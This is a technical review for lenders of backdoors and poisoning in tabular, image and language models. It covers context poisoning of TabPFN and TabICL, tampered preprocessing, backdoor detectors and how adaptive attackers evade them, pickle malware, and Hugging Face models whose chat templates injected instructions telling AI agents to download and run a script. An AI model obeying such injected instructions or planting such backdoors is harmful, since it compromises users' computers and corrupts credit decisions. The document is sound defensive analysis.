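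With ResNet50, a widely used image network, the square then succeeded on 97% to 99% of images in three tasks. It had no effect without a prompt. In one test without one, the network assigned 0.10% of images to the target class, the same rate as a clean network. The attack still worked when the buyer's prompt differed from the attacker's, and it worked nearly as well when the attacker used a similar set of photographs instead of the buyer's data. When the attacker used faces to prepare for a task about animals and vehicles, the square still worked on 79% of images, but the adapted model was only 11.5% accurate with ten classes to choose from, so a buyer would have rejected it.

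ResNet50's accuracy on its original task fell from 76.2% to about 72%, though Yang and colleagues say the network remained useful for that task. The drop is more than twenty standard errors on the 50,000 test images, so a buyer who compared the result with the published figure would notice it. On the buyer's task, the backdoored network did far better than the clean one, at 91% against 52% on one dataset, because the attacker had trained it on similar images. A buyer choosing between several downloads might well pick it for that reason.

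Both attacks were demonstrated on images. According to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*, researchers have no record of BadBone in deployed systems, and it depends on the buyer following the provider's recommended way of matching old output classes to new ones. The dormant backdoor uses a faint change across a whole picture, which a loan form can't contain. It also relies on the network representing concepts such as "dog" in much the same way for any collection of photographs, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent would be in loan tables with different columns. Tree ensembles don't undergo this kind of fine-tuning.

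A lender that adapts a downloaded neural network has to repeat its checks on the adapted model, because a clean result on the original file applies only to that file. A credit vendor could also easily meet BadBone's main requirement, since it knows what its customers will use the network for.

### Tabular foundation models

Pre-trained networks for tabular data, such as TabPFN and TabICL, base each prediction on a set of past loans, called the context. An attacker can therefore target the context as well as the weights.

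*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* tests triggers placed in the context rows, using two collections of computer-network traffic. The attacker adds the trigger to a few of 2,000 context rows, labels them harmless, and then adds the same trigger to malicious traffic. With 10 altered rows, TabPFN classified 96% of triggered attacks in the first collection as harmless, and TabICL classified 99.7% as harmless. In the second collection, the rates were 100% and 99.7%. Accuracy on ordinary traffic stayed near 100%.

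The main trigger was ten standard deviations above the mean, far enough out of range that an input check would stop it. Traffic data are also much easier to classify than loans. The attack had a success rate of zero against XGBoost in the same comparison, but only because the researchers trained XGBoost on clean rows, so the result doesn't measure its resistance. More reassuringly for lenders, an attacker who could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows entered the context didn't measurably reduce accuracy, even when choosing a fifth of them, though the researchers tried only one way of choosing.

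Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested a simpler attack that needs no trigger. The attacker knows a particular application in advance and adds copies of it, labelled with the wrong outcome, to the model's context. Across 30 tables, a single copy reversed 53% of TabICL's correct predictions and 65% of TabPFN's, and three copies reversed nearly all. Predictions for other rows hardly changed. The attack works for one applicant rather than for anyone who carries a pattern, so strictly speaking it isn't a backdoor, but a corrupt employee could use it in much the same way.

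On the table of credit data, one copy was much less effective:

| False copies in a context of 2,400 rows | TabICL | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 15% |
| 2 | 20% | 39% |
| 3 | 90% | 73% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

These figures are based on about 40 applicants for each network. Credit outcomes are noisy because some applicants repay while similar ones default, and this probably makes the networks give less weight to any single row.

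Alparslan counted a reversal only when the estimate crossed 50%. A lender's cutoff is much lower, so an applicant rejected at an estimated 19% default risk is already rated more likely to repay than to default. A false copy marked "repaid" would only have to lower that risk estimate further. In the experiment, copies with the correct label also strengthened predictions that were already on the right side of 50%. Three of them cut the weight TabPFN gave to the wrong outcome from 7% to 1% on average.

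Conventional models trained on the altered rows varied widely in how vulnerable they were. One false copy reversed 99% of a random forest's correct predictions, 52% of CatBoost's and 2% of a logistic regression's, averaged over the 30 tables. The new networks differ in how soon a false row can take effect. If their context comes from a live database, the row affects the very next prediction, and the attacker can delete it afterwards. Searching for exact duplicates of each new application found every false copy but also flagged about 2% of ordinary rows, and it would miss a near copy.

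If the lender freezes the context instead, it must inspect the context rows too. The pre-trained weights are the same for every customer and can't reproduce a fitted model's predictions on their own, so a vendor that delivers a TabPFN model "fitted" to lending must also deliver the context rows, values computed from them, or a connection to wherever they are stored. Confirming only that the weights match Prior Labs' official file would miss both of these attacks, because neither changes the weights.

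Both papers leave open what someone could do by altering the pre-trained weights. BadBone suggests that a frozen network can carry a backdoor that activates when the buyer supplies the steering input, and in TabPFN the context plays a similar role. But the default settings of TabPFN and TabICL would make such a backdoor harder to use. Both models average eight predictions, and for each they preprocess the fields differently, rearrange the columns and renumber the outcomes. A trigger tied to a column's position would often end up in the wrong place, and a backdoor that pushes towards "outcome 1" would favour approval in some of the eight predictions and rejection in others.

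### Clean weights in an altered wrapper

The code and configuration around the weights do that shuffling, and an attacker can tamper with them without changing the published weights. An attacker can also tamper with the preprocessing in front of any credit model in the same way. These cases are inferred from how scoring pipelines work, without measured success rates.

Many such edits affect too many applications to serve as a backdoor. If someone sets the cap on missed payments to zero, every applicant appears to have missed none, and the hold-out test exposes the change at once. Lookup tables contain many places for an edit that affects few applications. For example, a pipeline may replace each employer's name with a number that reflects how often its staff defaulted in the past. Suppose the table has 5,000 employers and a scorecard adds that number to the log-odds of default. Lowering one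 employer's entry by 2.1 cuts the predicted default risk of an applicant who names that employer from 30% to 5%. This is the same edit as the one to the scorecard's list of weights, but it is hidden among thousands of entries that nobody reads. It also resembles the change to two merchant codes in the transaction models.

An attacker can also change the value that replaces missing data, so that a blank field becomes a trigger. Tests are more likely to catch this because ordinary applicants leave fields blank too. Hiding a rule in the program code avoids this risk, and reading the code won't reveal the rule if it is in a compiled component.

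A lender with the training data can recalculate every median, cap and table entry and compare them with the delivered ones. It can also write its own preprocessing from the vendor's documentation, run the same applications through both versions and compare the numbers that reach the model. This comparison can detect altered stored values even if the lender doesn't know the trigger, but it can detect a conditional rule in the code only if one of the applications meets the rule's condition.

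Lenders that use a language model to read letters or bank statements also receive a template, which places fixed wording around each text before the model processes it. An attacker could add a sentence to the template that instructs the model to treat a certain phrase as evidence of good credit. The template is plain text and usually short, so a reviewer can read it in a minute, but a later update can change it without changing the weights.

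## Trials of backdoor detectors

A neural network has too many weights, and a large tree ensemble too many leaves, for a reviewer to read through. Backdoor detectors are programs that search a model, its training data or its inputs for hidden behaviour that the model has learned. Which detectors a lender can run depends on what it has access to. A lender that trained its own model on bought data has the training rows, one that bought a finished model has the weights or trees, and one that uses a vendor's server can only send in applications and read the scores. Most detectors come from research on images, and researchers have tried only a handful of them on tabular data.

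### Searching the training rows

Spectral signatures is a 2018 method for detecting poisoned rows in a training table. It uses a neural network's activations, the numbers that its internal units produce for a given row. Rows with the same trigger tend to shift the activations in the same direction, because the network has learned to react to the trigger. The lender trains a network on the whole table and records each row's activations in a late layer. For each outcome, the lender calculates the direction in which the activations vary most (the top singular vector), scores every row by how far it lies along that direction, and flags the highest-scoring rows as possibly poisoned.

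The method works best when the poisoned rows are numerous and unusual. If they make up a share p of the rows labelled "repaid" and lie at a distance d from the rest, they add p(1 − p)d² to the variance in that direction. When d is ten standard deviations and the ordinary variance is 1, poisoned rows that make up 2% of the class add about 2, which makes the direction easy to find. At 0.2% they add only 0.2, and a harmless difference between borrowers may produce more variance in another direction.

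Pleiter and colleagues tried the method on TabNet, with 64 activations per row, and rated it the best of the three defences they tested. In most cases the poisoned rows were clearly separated from the clean ones. With in-bounds triggers, the separation was weaker in the forest data and disappeared in the collision data. A clean model already assigned most of the collision records with these triggers to the target class, so their activations weren't unusual.

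The researchers then assumed an attacker who knew about the defence. The attacker chose trigger values that made the poisoned rows resemble genuine rows with the target outcome, and the method mostly failed to separate the two. The poisoned rows in the forest data still stood out, but the scores in a class the attacker hadn't touched showed a similar pattern, so a lender could easily have mistaken genuine records for poisoned ones.

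CatBack, the attack that shifts many columns at once, was also hard to detect. Tajalli and colleagues told the defender the poisoning rate, which a real lender wouldn't know, and let it remove 1.5 times that share of rows. At a rate of 2% in a table of 100,000 rows, the defender would remove 3,000, at least 1,000 of them clean. Even with this help, and with the settings the researchers considered least favourable to the attacker, the defence failed in more than three quarters of cases. It did best on the bank-marketing data.

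General-purpose outlier detectors need only the table, so a lender can use them with any model. Tajalli and colleagues tried two common ones on tables with 2% of rows poisoned. Isolation Forest flags rows that a few random splits can isolate. In the census table, it flagged 520 of 26,048 rows, the same number as were poisoned, but caught none of the poisoned ones. Picking 520 rows at random would have caught about ten. In the forest table, it flagged 9,296 rows and again caught none, while random picks would have caught about 186. This is probably because CatBack steers altered rows towards the most common values, which makes them look more ordinary than many genuine rows.

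DBSCAN, which flags rows outside dense clusters, did little better. It flagged 55% of the rows in the census table and caught 18% of the poisoned ones, fewer than a random sample of the same size would have caught. In the forest table it flagged 14% of the rows and caught 23% of the poisoned ones.

### Trigger inversion and the two-outcome problem

A lender with a network's weights but no training data can try to reconstruct the trigger. Trigger inversion searches for the smallest change to the input that pushes many different records to one outcome. The best-known version, Neural Cleanse (2019), starts with some clean records and one possible outcome. It applies the same change to every record and uses the network's gradients to adjust that change until most records receive the outcome, while penalising large changes. It then repeats the search for each of the other outcomes. In a clean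 network, the changes should be broadly similar in size. A backdoor creates a shortcut to its target outcome, so that outcome should need a much smaller change.

Neural Cleanse decides what counts as "much smaller" with an anomaly index:

index = |Lᵢ − m| / (1.4826 × MAD)

Lᵢ is the size of the change for outcome i, and m is the median size. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median of the distances |Lᵢ − m|. The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes are normally distributed. An outcome is suspicious if its change is unusually small and its index exceeds 2.

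An approve/reject model has only two outcomes, so there are only two sizes, L₁ and L₂. Each is |L₁ − L₂| / 2 from their median, so the MAD is also |L₁ − L₂| / 2, and the index is 1 / 1.4826, or 0.6745, for both outcomes. For example, if pushing applicants to rejection takes a change of size 40 and pushing them to approval takes one of size 2, the median is 21, both sizes are 19 away from it, and the index is 0.67. The index would still be 0.67 if a backdoor reduced the 2 to 0.1. If the two sizes were equal, the formula would divide zero by zero.

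Tajalli and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on three neural networks for each of four two-class tables, with and without a backdoor. Of the 24 scores, 23 lie between 0.66 and 0.69, and the other is 0.37. They conclude that CatBack evades the defence and connect the value 0.67 with the spread of a Laplace distribution. A simpler explanation, from the derivation above, is that the index can hardly take any other value. The small differences probably come from details of the program. These trials couldn't have detected any backdoor, however crude, so they are no evidence that CatBack is stealthy.

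Neural Cleanse also failed on the forest data, which provide a fair test because they have seven classes. The three backdoored networks scored 0.003, 0.005 and 1.52, all below the threshold. A clean network had the highest score on these data, 1.91.

Pleiter and colleagues recognise that Neural Cleanse fails with two classes, and they point to a method that Xiang, Miller and Kesidis published in 2022 for this case. It compares records instead of outcomes. It finds a change that flips one record's outcome, then measures how often the same change flips the outcomes of other records. If the model has a backdoor, such changes should work on many records. Pleiter and colleagues consider the method effective but didn't try it on tabular data.

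A lender that can train clean models of the same design could instead run the inversion on, say, 20 of its own models and the delivered one, and compare the sizes of the changes that lead to approval. If the delivered model were clean and trained in the same way, its change would be the smallest of the 21 only about 5% of the time. This comparison works for models with only two outcomes, but no one has published a trial of it on credit models.

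### Beatrix

For each record, Beatrix computes a Gram matrix, a table of the products of pairs of the network's activations, which shows which units respond at the same time. It uses clean records to set the normal range for these products, then measures how far other records depart from that range and combines the departures into a score, J*. If the natural logarithm of J* exceeds 2, the model probably contains a backdoor.

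Against CatBack, the logarithm of Beatrix's score was −0.394 in 11 of the 12 trials on two-class tables. This is the logarithm of 0.6745, the same constant that Neural Cleanse produces. Beatrix apparently standardises its score across outcomes in the same way. If so, these 11 results are uninformative too, although Tajalli and colleagues take them as a sign that the poisoned records look normal. On the seven-class forest data, the logarithms were −0.39, −0.04 and 0.11, so Beatrix did miss the backdoor there.

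### Fine-pruning

Fine-pruning is meant to remove a backdoor without first checking whether the model has one. The lender runs clean records through the network and ranks the neurons (the network's internal units) by how strongly they respond. It deletes the least active ones, because neurons that are idle on clean records may be the ones that respond to the trigger. It then trains the remaining network on clean records to recover the lost accuracy.

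Pleiter and colleagues tested this on FT-Transformer with the forest data and a trigger in one column. They retrained the model on 20,000 clean records.

| Stage | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored network | 95.4% | 99.7% |
| After deleting neurons | 70.2% | 1.7% |
| After retraining | 92.1% | 4.2% |

The researchers almost eliminated the backdoor, but they had to delete half the output neurons in the layers they pruned, and accuracy fell by 3.3 percentage points. Clean accuracy fell from the start, while the attack success rate began to fall only after about 20% of the neurons were gone, which suggests that the same neurons served both the backdoor and the model's normal predictions. The researchers could stop pruning once the trigger no longer worked because they knew what it was, but a lender would see only the drop in accuracy and wouldn't know when to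 stop.

Tajalli and colleagues deleted up to 90% of the neurons in the layers they pruned, then briefly retrained the models. Before this, CatBack succeeded on at least 93% of triggered records in every case. The table shows its success rate afterwards.

| Data | SAINT | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Census income | 84.3% | 25.4% |
| Bank marketing | 99.96% | 23.3% |
| Forest cover | 65.5% | 98.7% |
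| Card fraud | 91.5% | 0.15% |
| Particle collisions | 77.7% | 64.0% |

Fine-pruning seems to have worked in three of the ten cases, all with FT-Transformer. In those three, the attack's success rate afterwards was close to or below the share of ordinary records in the target class. In the bank-marketing case, fine-pruning also lowered accuracy by more than five points. A lender couldn't tell from its own tests whether fine-pruning had worked.

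### Weight analysis and the TrojAI programme

Weight analysis examines the numbers in the model file without scoring any records. The tester collects many models of the same kind, some clean and some she has backdoored. She calculates summary statistics for each layer of each model, such as the largest weight, the spread of the weights and the singular values, which measure the strength of the layer's main directions. She then trains an ordinary classifier to distinguish clean models from backdoored ones using these statistics, and applies it to the suspect model.

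The largest trial of this and other methods was TrojAI, a programme that started in 2020 under IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes its design and results. The organisers trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, in 27 sets covering images, text, simulated robots and computer security. Research teams received part of most sets to develop their detectors, which they then submitted as finished programs. NIST, the US standards institute, ran these programs offline on models the teams hadn't seen.

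Two of the sets resemble credit scoring in form, because the models read one row of features and chose between two outcomes. In one set, small neural networks classified PDF files as harmless or malicious from 135 numbers, such as the page count. The organisers planted triggers of 3 to 30 important features, with the most common or least common values, and left all labels correct. These triggers are similar to the in-bounds trigger that Pleiter and colleagues used on loans. In the other set, networks classified Android apps from yes-or-no features, such as the permissions an app requests. The organisers limited the trigger to entries that a real app's author could change, much as a loan applicant can choose only some fields.

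The table shows results for two versions of weight analysis. One uses layer statistics, and the other feeds individual weights into a logistic regression. AUC is the chance that the detector ranks a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one.

| Task of the models | Layer statistics, AUC | Individual weights, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying PDF files | 0.99 | – |
| Classifying Android apps | 0.99 | – |
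| Classifying network traffic | 0.72 | – |
| Finding objects in pictures (2023) | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Answering questions about a text (2023) | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Navigating a fixed grid | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Navigating a random grid | 0.95 | 0.89 |

The first two rows are the most encouraging detector results for models that resemble a credit model, but they depend heavily on the detector's design. Another team's methods scored 0.67 and 0.80 on the PDF models from the weights alone, and the team reached 0.91 when it also measured how the weights would respond to inputs carrying candidate triggers. On network traffic, the layer statistics gave worse probabilities than a constant answer of 50%. Their average logarithmic penalty was 0.97, compared with 0.69 for the constant answer, so some of the wrong verdicts were evidently confident.

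Reese and colleagues also found that detecting backdoors from weights became harder as networks grew, since a large network can spread a backdoor over many small changes. They expect detection to be hardest when the task is simple and the network has far more capacity than the task needs. A large pre-trained network that scores loans from a few dozen columns could be such a case.

Detection is easier when the tester knows the weights a model started from. If a vendor has fine-tuned a public network, the tester can subtract the official weights and examine only the differences. Networks trained from random starting weights are harder to compare because equivalent neurons end up in different positions. Sorting each layer's weights by size partly solves this. On small networks that read handwritten digits, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. On networks fine-tuned for street scenes, where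 the positions already matched, it made detection worse.

A lender would need a collection of reference models to use these methods. In one TrojAI experiment on pictures of clothing, 20 reference models were enough for an AUC above 0.95, and the method could still reach 0.99 when the suspect models carried a different kind of trigger from the reference models. A lender with training data could manage to train that many, but a lender with only the finished model would have to guess how the vendor trained it.

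Reese and colleagues judge that trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in the competition overall, particularly for larger models, though it takes much more computing time than weight analysis. They also report that a method developed for one kind of data often failed on another until the team reworked it. Success on images is therefore weak evidence that the same program will work on loan tables.

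False alarms were a problem throughout the programme. Clean models often learned shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grass, and detectors flagged these as backdoors. A credit model could learn a similar shortcut if, for example, a past promotion had attracted unusually reliable borrowers for one loan purpose. An inversion program might then flag that purpose as a trigger. The lender would probably want to know about the shortcut, but would be wrong to accuse the vendor of sabotage.

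TrojAI also scored attempts at repair, using a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (share of the attack success rate removed) × (accuracy after ÷ accuracy before)

A perfect repair scores 1. The fine-pruning trial by Pleiter and colleagues scores 0.92, while CatBack's SAINT network on the bank-marketing data scores almost zero. In a snapshot of TrojAI's results for language models, the best repair scored 0.52. Reese and colleagues say complete removal is unsolved. They also consider the older detection methods impractical for large language models, because these models accept too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract topic. A lender that uses a large language model to read letters or bank statements would therefore benefit less from these detectors than a lender with a small scoring network.

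Most of these methods also assume that nobody has tampered with the network's structure. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) surveys backdoors that attackers build into that structure, such as an extra branch that takes over when the trigger appears. Pruning and trigger inversion rarely work against these backdoors. In one image experiment cited in the survey, researchers reset all the weights and retrained the network on clean data. The structural backdoor still succeeded 96.2% of the time, while an ordinary backdoor succeeded less than 2% of the time.

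TrojAI excluded structural backdoors because a buyer can compare a network's structure with the published design. This comparison is best done by software, since only 37% of the professional reviewers in another study noticed an added branch. It also requires a published design, which a vendor's custom network may not have. Childress and colleagues count one TrojAI round as structural, which conflicts with the programme's own account.

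### Searching with queries alone

A lender that can only submit applications can look for a trigger by trying different values. Pleiter and colleagues did this one column at a time and included values slightly outside the normal range. They wrote each value into every test record and counted how many records received each outcome.

The search often mistook important columns for triggers. In one forest-data model, the trigger was a high elevation, which sent nearly every record to the target class. But high elevations also sent nearly every record to a single class in a clean model. The backdoored model also had a second range of elevations that sent records to a class the attacker hadn't chosen. When the trigger was in slope, a minor column, the search no longer found these false triggers and could identify the real one.

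The same problem arose in the loan data, where one value of the loan's sub-grade was enough to give more than 90% of loans the same outcome in a clean model. Pleiter and colleagues also found that changing only one column of a two-column trigger didn't always activate the backdoor fully, so the search would probably report the sub-grade and miss the real trigger. Such influential columns are also the main difficulty in using the method by Xiang and co-authors on tables, since a change to the sub-grade that alters one loan's outcome would also work on other loans, even without a backdoor.

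At the table size and scoring speed assumed earlier, testing columns one at a time takes five minutes for 1,000 applications, while testing every pair takes about five days.

A lender could shorten the search and avoid many false leads by trying only fields that an applicant can choose. Searching through rounded amounts, terms and purposes takes 39 seconds for one applicant, so it would take about 11 hours for 1,000 rejected applicants. A combination that got most of them approved would be suspicious if an independent challenger model still rejected them. The plan is untested and needs nearly 400 million scores, which would be very expensive if a vendor charged for each one.

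### What a lender with a tree ensemble can use

Neither Pleiter and colleagues nor Tajalli and colleagues report results for a defence on XGBoost, although both showed that it learns backdoors readily. Several of the defences rely on parts that a tree ensemble doesn't have.

| Method | What it relies on | Position for a tree ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier detection | Training rows | Works unchanged |
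| Spectral signatures, Beatrix | Activations | No direct counterpart |
| Neural Cleanse | Gradients | No direct counterpart; a search by queries could replace it |
| Fine-pruning | Idle neurons | No direct counterpart; the lender could remove idle leaves |
| Weight analysis | Statistics of the weights | The lender could use statistics of leaves and splits |
| Trying values | Scores | Works unchanged |

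The lender could still use spectral signatures to screen a table it has bought. It would train a neural network on the rows just for screening, remove the suspicious rows, and fit its tree ensemble to the rest. Poisoned rows affect both kinds of model, as CatBack's success on XGBoost confirms, so the network should react to the same trigger. But this screening would not protect against an attacker who edits the finished trees.

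Removing idle leaves would be a defense against edited trees. In the earlier example, sixty leaves worth −0.04 each lowered an applicant's estimated risk from 18% to 2%. If a lender set every leaf that none of 10,000 clean applications reached to zero, those sixty would probably be among them, and the estimate would return to about 18%. Removing leaves would also change the scores of honest applicants with unusual circumstances, and the lender would have to measure how much accuracy the model lost.

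Weight analysis may be the easiest to adapt because trees train quickly. XGBoost took 13 seconds on a credit table of 105,000 rows, and at that speed a lender could train 500 clean and 500 backdoored ensembles in under four hours. It could then compare their leaf values, path lengths and split points with those of the delivered model. The comparison would be fair only if the lender used the vendor's training settings and similar data.

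### Adaptive attackers and false alarms

A detector's measured catch rate applies to the attacks used in the trial. An attacker who can run the same detector can test his model first and will deliver only one that passes. Pleiter and colleagues' second experiment suggests how much difference knowing the detector can make. A lender can make such testing harder by keeping its reference models and thresholds private, but it shouldn't expect a published catch rate to hold against an attacker who has prepared for the detector.

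Even against an unprepared attacker, most alarms may be false. A detector that catches 90% of backdoored models and raises a false alarm on 5% of clean ones would have an AUC of 0.98, close to the best TrojAI results, if the scores of both groups follow normal curves of equal width. If 1 model in 1,000 had a backdoor, there would be 100 backdoored models among 100,000. The detector would flag 90 of them and 4,995 of the 99,900 clean models, so only 90 of its 5,085 alarms, or 1.8%, would be correct. The rate of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption, since nobody has measured the true rate for credit models.

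A pass is more informative than an alarm, though mainly because backdoors are rare. Ten of the 94,915 models that passed would be backdoored, so a pass would lower the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,500. An alarm is more informative if the lender already has grounds for suspicion. If the chance of a backdoor was 1 in 10 before the test, two in three alarms would be correct.

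Running a second detector with the same error rates on the flagged models would raise the share of correct alarms from 1.8% to about 24% if the two detectors' errors were independent. They may well not be, because a clean model with one dominant column could trigger false alarms in both.

If 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, a single detector that catches 90% of backdoors would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.09% for half of its alarms to be correct. None of the TrojAI sets was large enough to establish such a low rate. The PDF test set contained 120 models, about half of them clean. A detector that raised no false alarms on 60 clean models could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 5%, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate was below 0.09% would take about 3,300 clean models with no false alarms.

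## Field evidence: public model hubs and lenders

Investigators have found many harmful files on public model hubs, and these files carried malware or malicious instructions. These cases show that attackers use model files to reach victims, but not that anyone has tampered with how a credit model scores applicants.

### Why opening a model file can run code

Many Python programs save trained models with pickle, a format that can run commands when a program opens the file. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python carries out one by one to rebuild the saved object. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) counts 68 kinds of instruction. Most create simple items such as a number or a list, but six can import code or call a function, and whoever made the file chooses the function. Pickle needs this ability to rebuild complicated objects, but it also allows an attacker's command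 to run before the lender has scored any applications.

This matters for credit scoring because scikit-learn, a Python library for conventional models such as logistic regression and random forests, offers pickle and its relative joblib as standard ways to save a model. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, cite a survey of Python developers in which 67% used scikit-learn and 22% used XGBoost. They also compared the formats in which these and other libraries save models:

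| Format | What the file holds | Whether opening it can run an attacker's code |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle, joblib | Instructions for rebuilding any Python object | Yes, by design |
| Skops (for scikit-learn) | A description of the model, with unfamiliar parts for the user to approve | It shouldn't, but researchers found ways, since fixed |
| ONNX | A calculation built from a limited set of permitted operations | Unlikely |
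| XGBoost's JSON format | Splits and leaf values | The file contains no executable code |

Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face created for neural networks, stores only weights, so the code that defines the network has to come from somewhere else. If the stranger who supplied the weights also supplies that code, the buyer still has to trust the code.

A model file can run code even if it is stored as text. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown vulnerabilities in skops and in Keras, a neural network library, that all let a model file do this. Both libraries use JSON, a plain text format, to describe Python objects, and they turn that description back into working code when they load the file. XGBoost's loader only has to rebuild trees, so a lender can reasonably ask for an XGBoost model in JSON. XGBoost's documentation recommends pickle for saving the training settings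 as well, but a lender doesn't need those settings to score applications.

None of these formats removes a learned backdoor. A JSON file stores tampered leaves the same way as any others, and a faithful conversion of a suspicious pickle file to a safer format preserves every score, including the scores of applications that contain the trigger.

Pickle also remains common. Ohayon and colleagues report that users uploaded more than 1.3 million pickle-based files to Hugging Face over two quarters, compared with about 900,000 safetensors files. PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, has a restricted loader that blocks the dangerous instructions, but it rejects about 15% of the files on Hugging Face.

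### How well file scanners work

Most pickle scanners list the functions a file would import, without loading the file, and compare them with lists of safe and dangerous functions. This shows which functions the file uses but not what it uses them for, and some functions are common in both harmless models and attacks. Ohayon and colleagues estimate that about 98% of the "unsafe" flags on Hugging Face are wrong. General antivirus programs look for known malware and rarely recognise an attack written for a model file.

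SafePickle, a scanner built by Ohayon and colleagues, measures how often each kind of instruction occurs and gives the proportions to a classifier. They tested it and five existing tools on 727 files from Hugging Face, 79 of them malicious, and on another team's collection of 82 malicious and 255 clean files. They trained SafePickle on only part of the Hugging Face collection.

| Scanner | Malicious files caught, first collection | Clean files flagged, first collection | Malicious files caught, second collection | Clean files flagged, second collection |
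|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafePickle (random forest) | 87.5% | 3.1% | 93.0% | 39.2% |
| PickleScan | 97.5% | 100% | 97.2% | 7.5% |
| ModelScan | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fickling | 57.1% | 14.3% | 88.2% | 42.9% |
| ClamAV (antivirus) | 3.8% | 0.2% | 26.8% | 0.9% |
| VirusTotal (many antivirus engines) | 7.7% | 0.2% | 7.7% | 7.2% |

SafePickle clearly did best on the first collection. On the second, it flagged 39% of the clean files and did much worse than PickleScan, a free tool that Hugging Face already runs. PickleScan's false-alarm rate fell from 100% on the first collection to 7.5% on the second, probably because the clean files in the first looked unusually suspicious. ModelScan flagged everything, perhaps partly because any reported issue counted as a detection.

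The paper's headline comparison also overstates SafePickle's lead. It reports an F1 score of 90 for SafePickle and 63 for the best existing scanner. F1 combines the share of malicious files caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The rates in the table imply a score of about 82 for SafePickle. The published 90 matches an average of the scores for malicious and clean files, whereas the existing scanners' figures appear to cover only malicious files.

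One of the malicious files that Ohayon and colleagues found on Hugging Face is especially relevant to lenders. It was a joblib file whose imports looked like those of an ordinary scikit-learn model, but loading it ran an operating-system command. ClamAV marked it as suspicious, while the hub's other scanners labelled it safe. Attackers and researchers have also disguised malicious files in other ways that scanners miss.

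The hub can also label a file "Safe" when none of its scanners supports the file's format. With Hugging Face's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded demonstration attacks several weeks after the vulnerabilities became public. Two malicious files in the skops format, which none of the scanners supports, received the final label "Safe". One scanner had returned "No issue" and another "not a model". The hub also labeled harmless Keras models containing a custom function "Unsafe".

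Labels like these seem to influence people. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 62 practitioners and analysed the answers of the 53 who had loaded or shared models. The survey showed them code that loads a Keras model with an option called "safe mode" turned off or on. Turning it on raised their average comfort from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10, and the number worried about hidden code fell from 44 to 8. For PyTorch's restricted loader, comfort rose only from 5.9 to 7.0. A hub with scanners would make 39 of the 53 more comfortable. The researchers recruited this small sample through social media and personal contacts, so the figures may not hold for bank staff. The respondents' confidence in safe mode was misplaced. Google's security team told the researchers that it didn't consider safe mode reliable enough to be a security boundary.

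### Malicious models on Hugging Face

Counts of malicious models vary widely with what investigators look for. By April 2025, according to Digregorio and colleagues, the security company Protect AI had scanned 1.41 million Hugging Face repositories and reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. These were warnings, many of them presumably false. Another team, which counted attacks rather than warnings, monitored the hub for three months and found 91 malicious models.

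The widest recent search comes from malspark, a security project. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November. It found five malicious models, or about 1 repository in 655,000. By the next day, they had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. There may be fewer victims than the title suggests, because Hugging Face counts downloads and one person can download a file several times. 黃, in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, an article on the Hong Kong news site HK01, reports 2,807 downloads by 29 November, by which time Hugging Face had removed all five models.

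The five models were language models in GGUF, a format for running such models on a personal computer. Düzgün's published tool looks for malicious chat templates (the wording a program places around each message) and for extra data after the weights. The count therefore probably leaves out most pickle malware and can't include learned backdoors, so it isn't an estimate of how many models on the hub are dangerous.

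Two of the models came from an account called Mir2k. Both contained a Windows program for controlling the victim's computer, placed after the weights, where software that loads GGUF files never reads. Their chat templates were clean until 26 November, when the attacker replaced them with ones that made the models begin every answer with a command. If the user ran it, the command would unpack and start the hidden program. This was a real attack delivered through an update, so a buyer who had read the templates the day before would have found nothing wrong. Antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert on the files, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026).

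The other three models, from the account timdedid, come closer to a backdoor because an input pattern activated hidden behaviour. When the user's message contained a common phrase, the template added a false system instruction telling any AI agent with command-line access to download and run a script. But the rule was in a readable template, not in the weights, and its purpose was to take over a computer, not to change a decision. A lender could encounter such a file if it ran a downloaded language model to read bank statements, but not if it used only a tree ensemble.

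HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes how an attacker imitated OpenAI in May 2026. The attacker created a repository that copied the model card of OpenAI's Privacy Filter almost word for word, with instructions to run a loading script. The script displayed fake training output while it fetched a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows computers.

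The repository reached first place on the hub's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. The security company HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns and looked automatically generated. The true number of victims is unknown. A lender looking for TabPFN on the hub should therefore not treat a familiar model card or a high download count as evidence that it has the right file.

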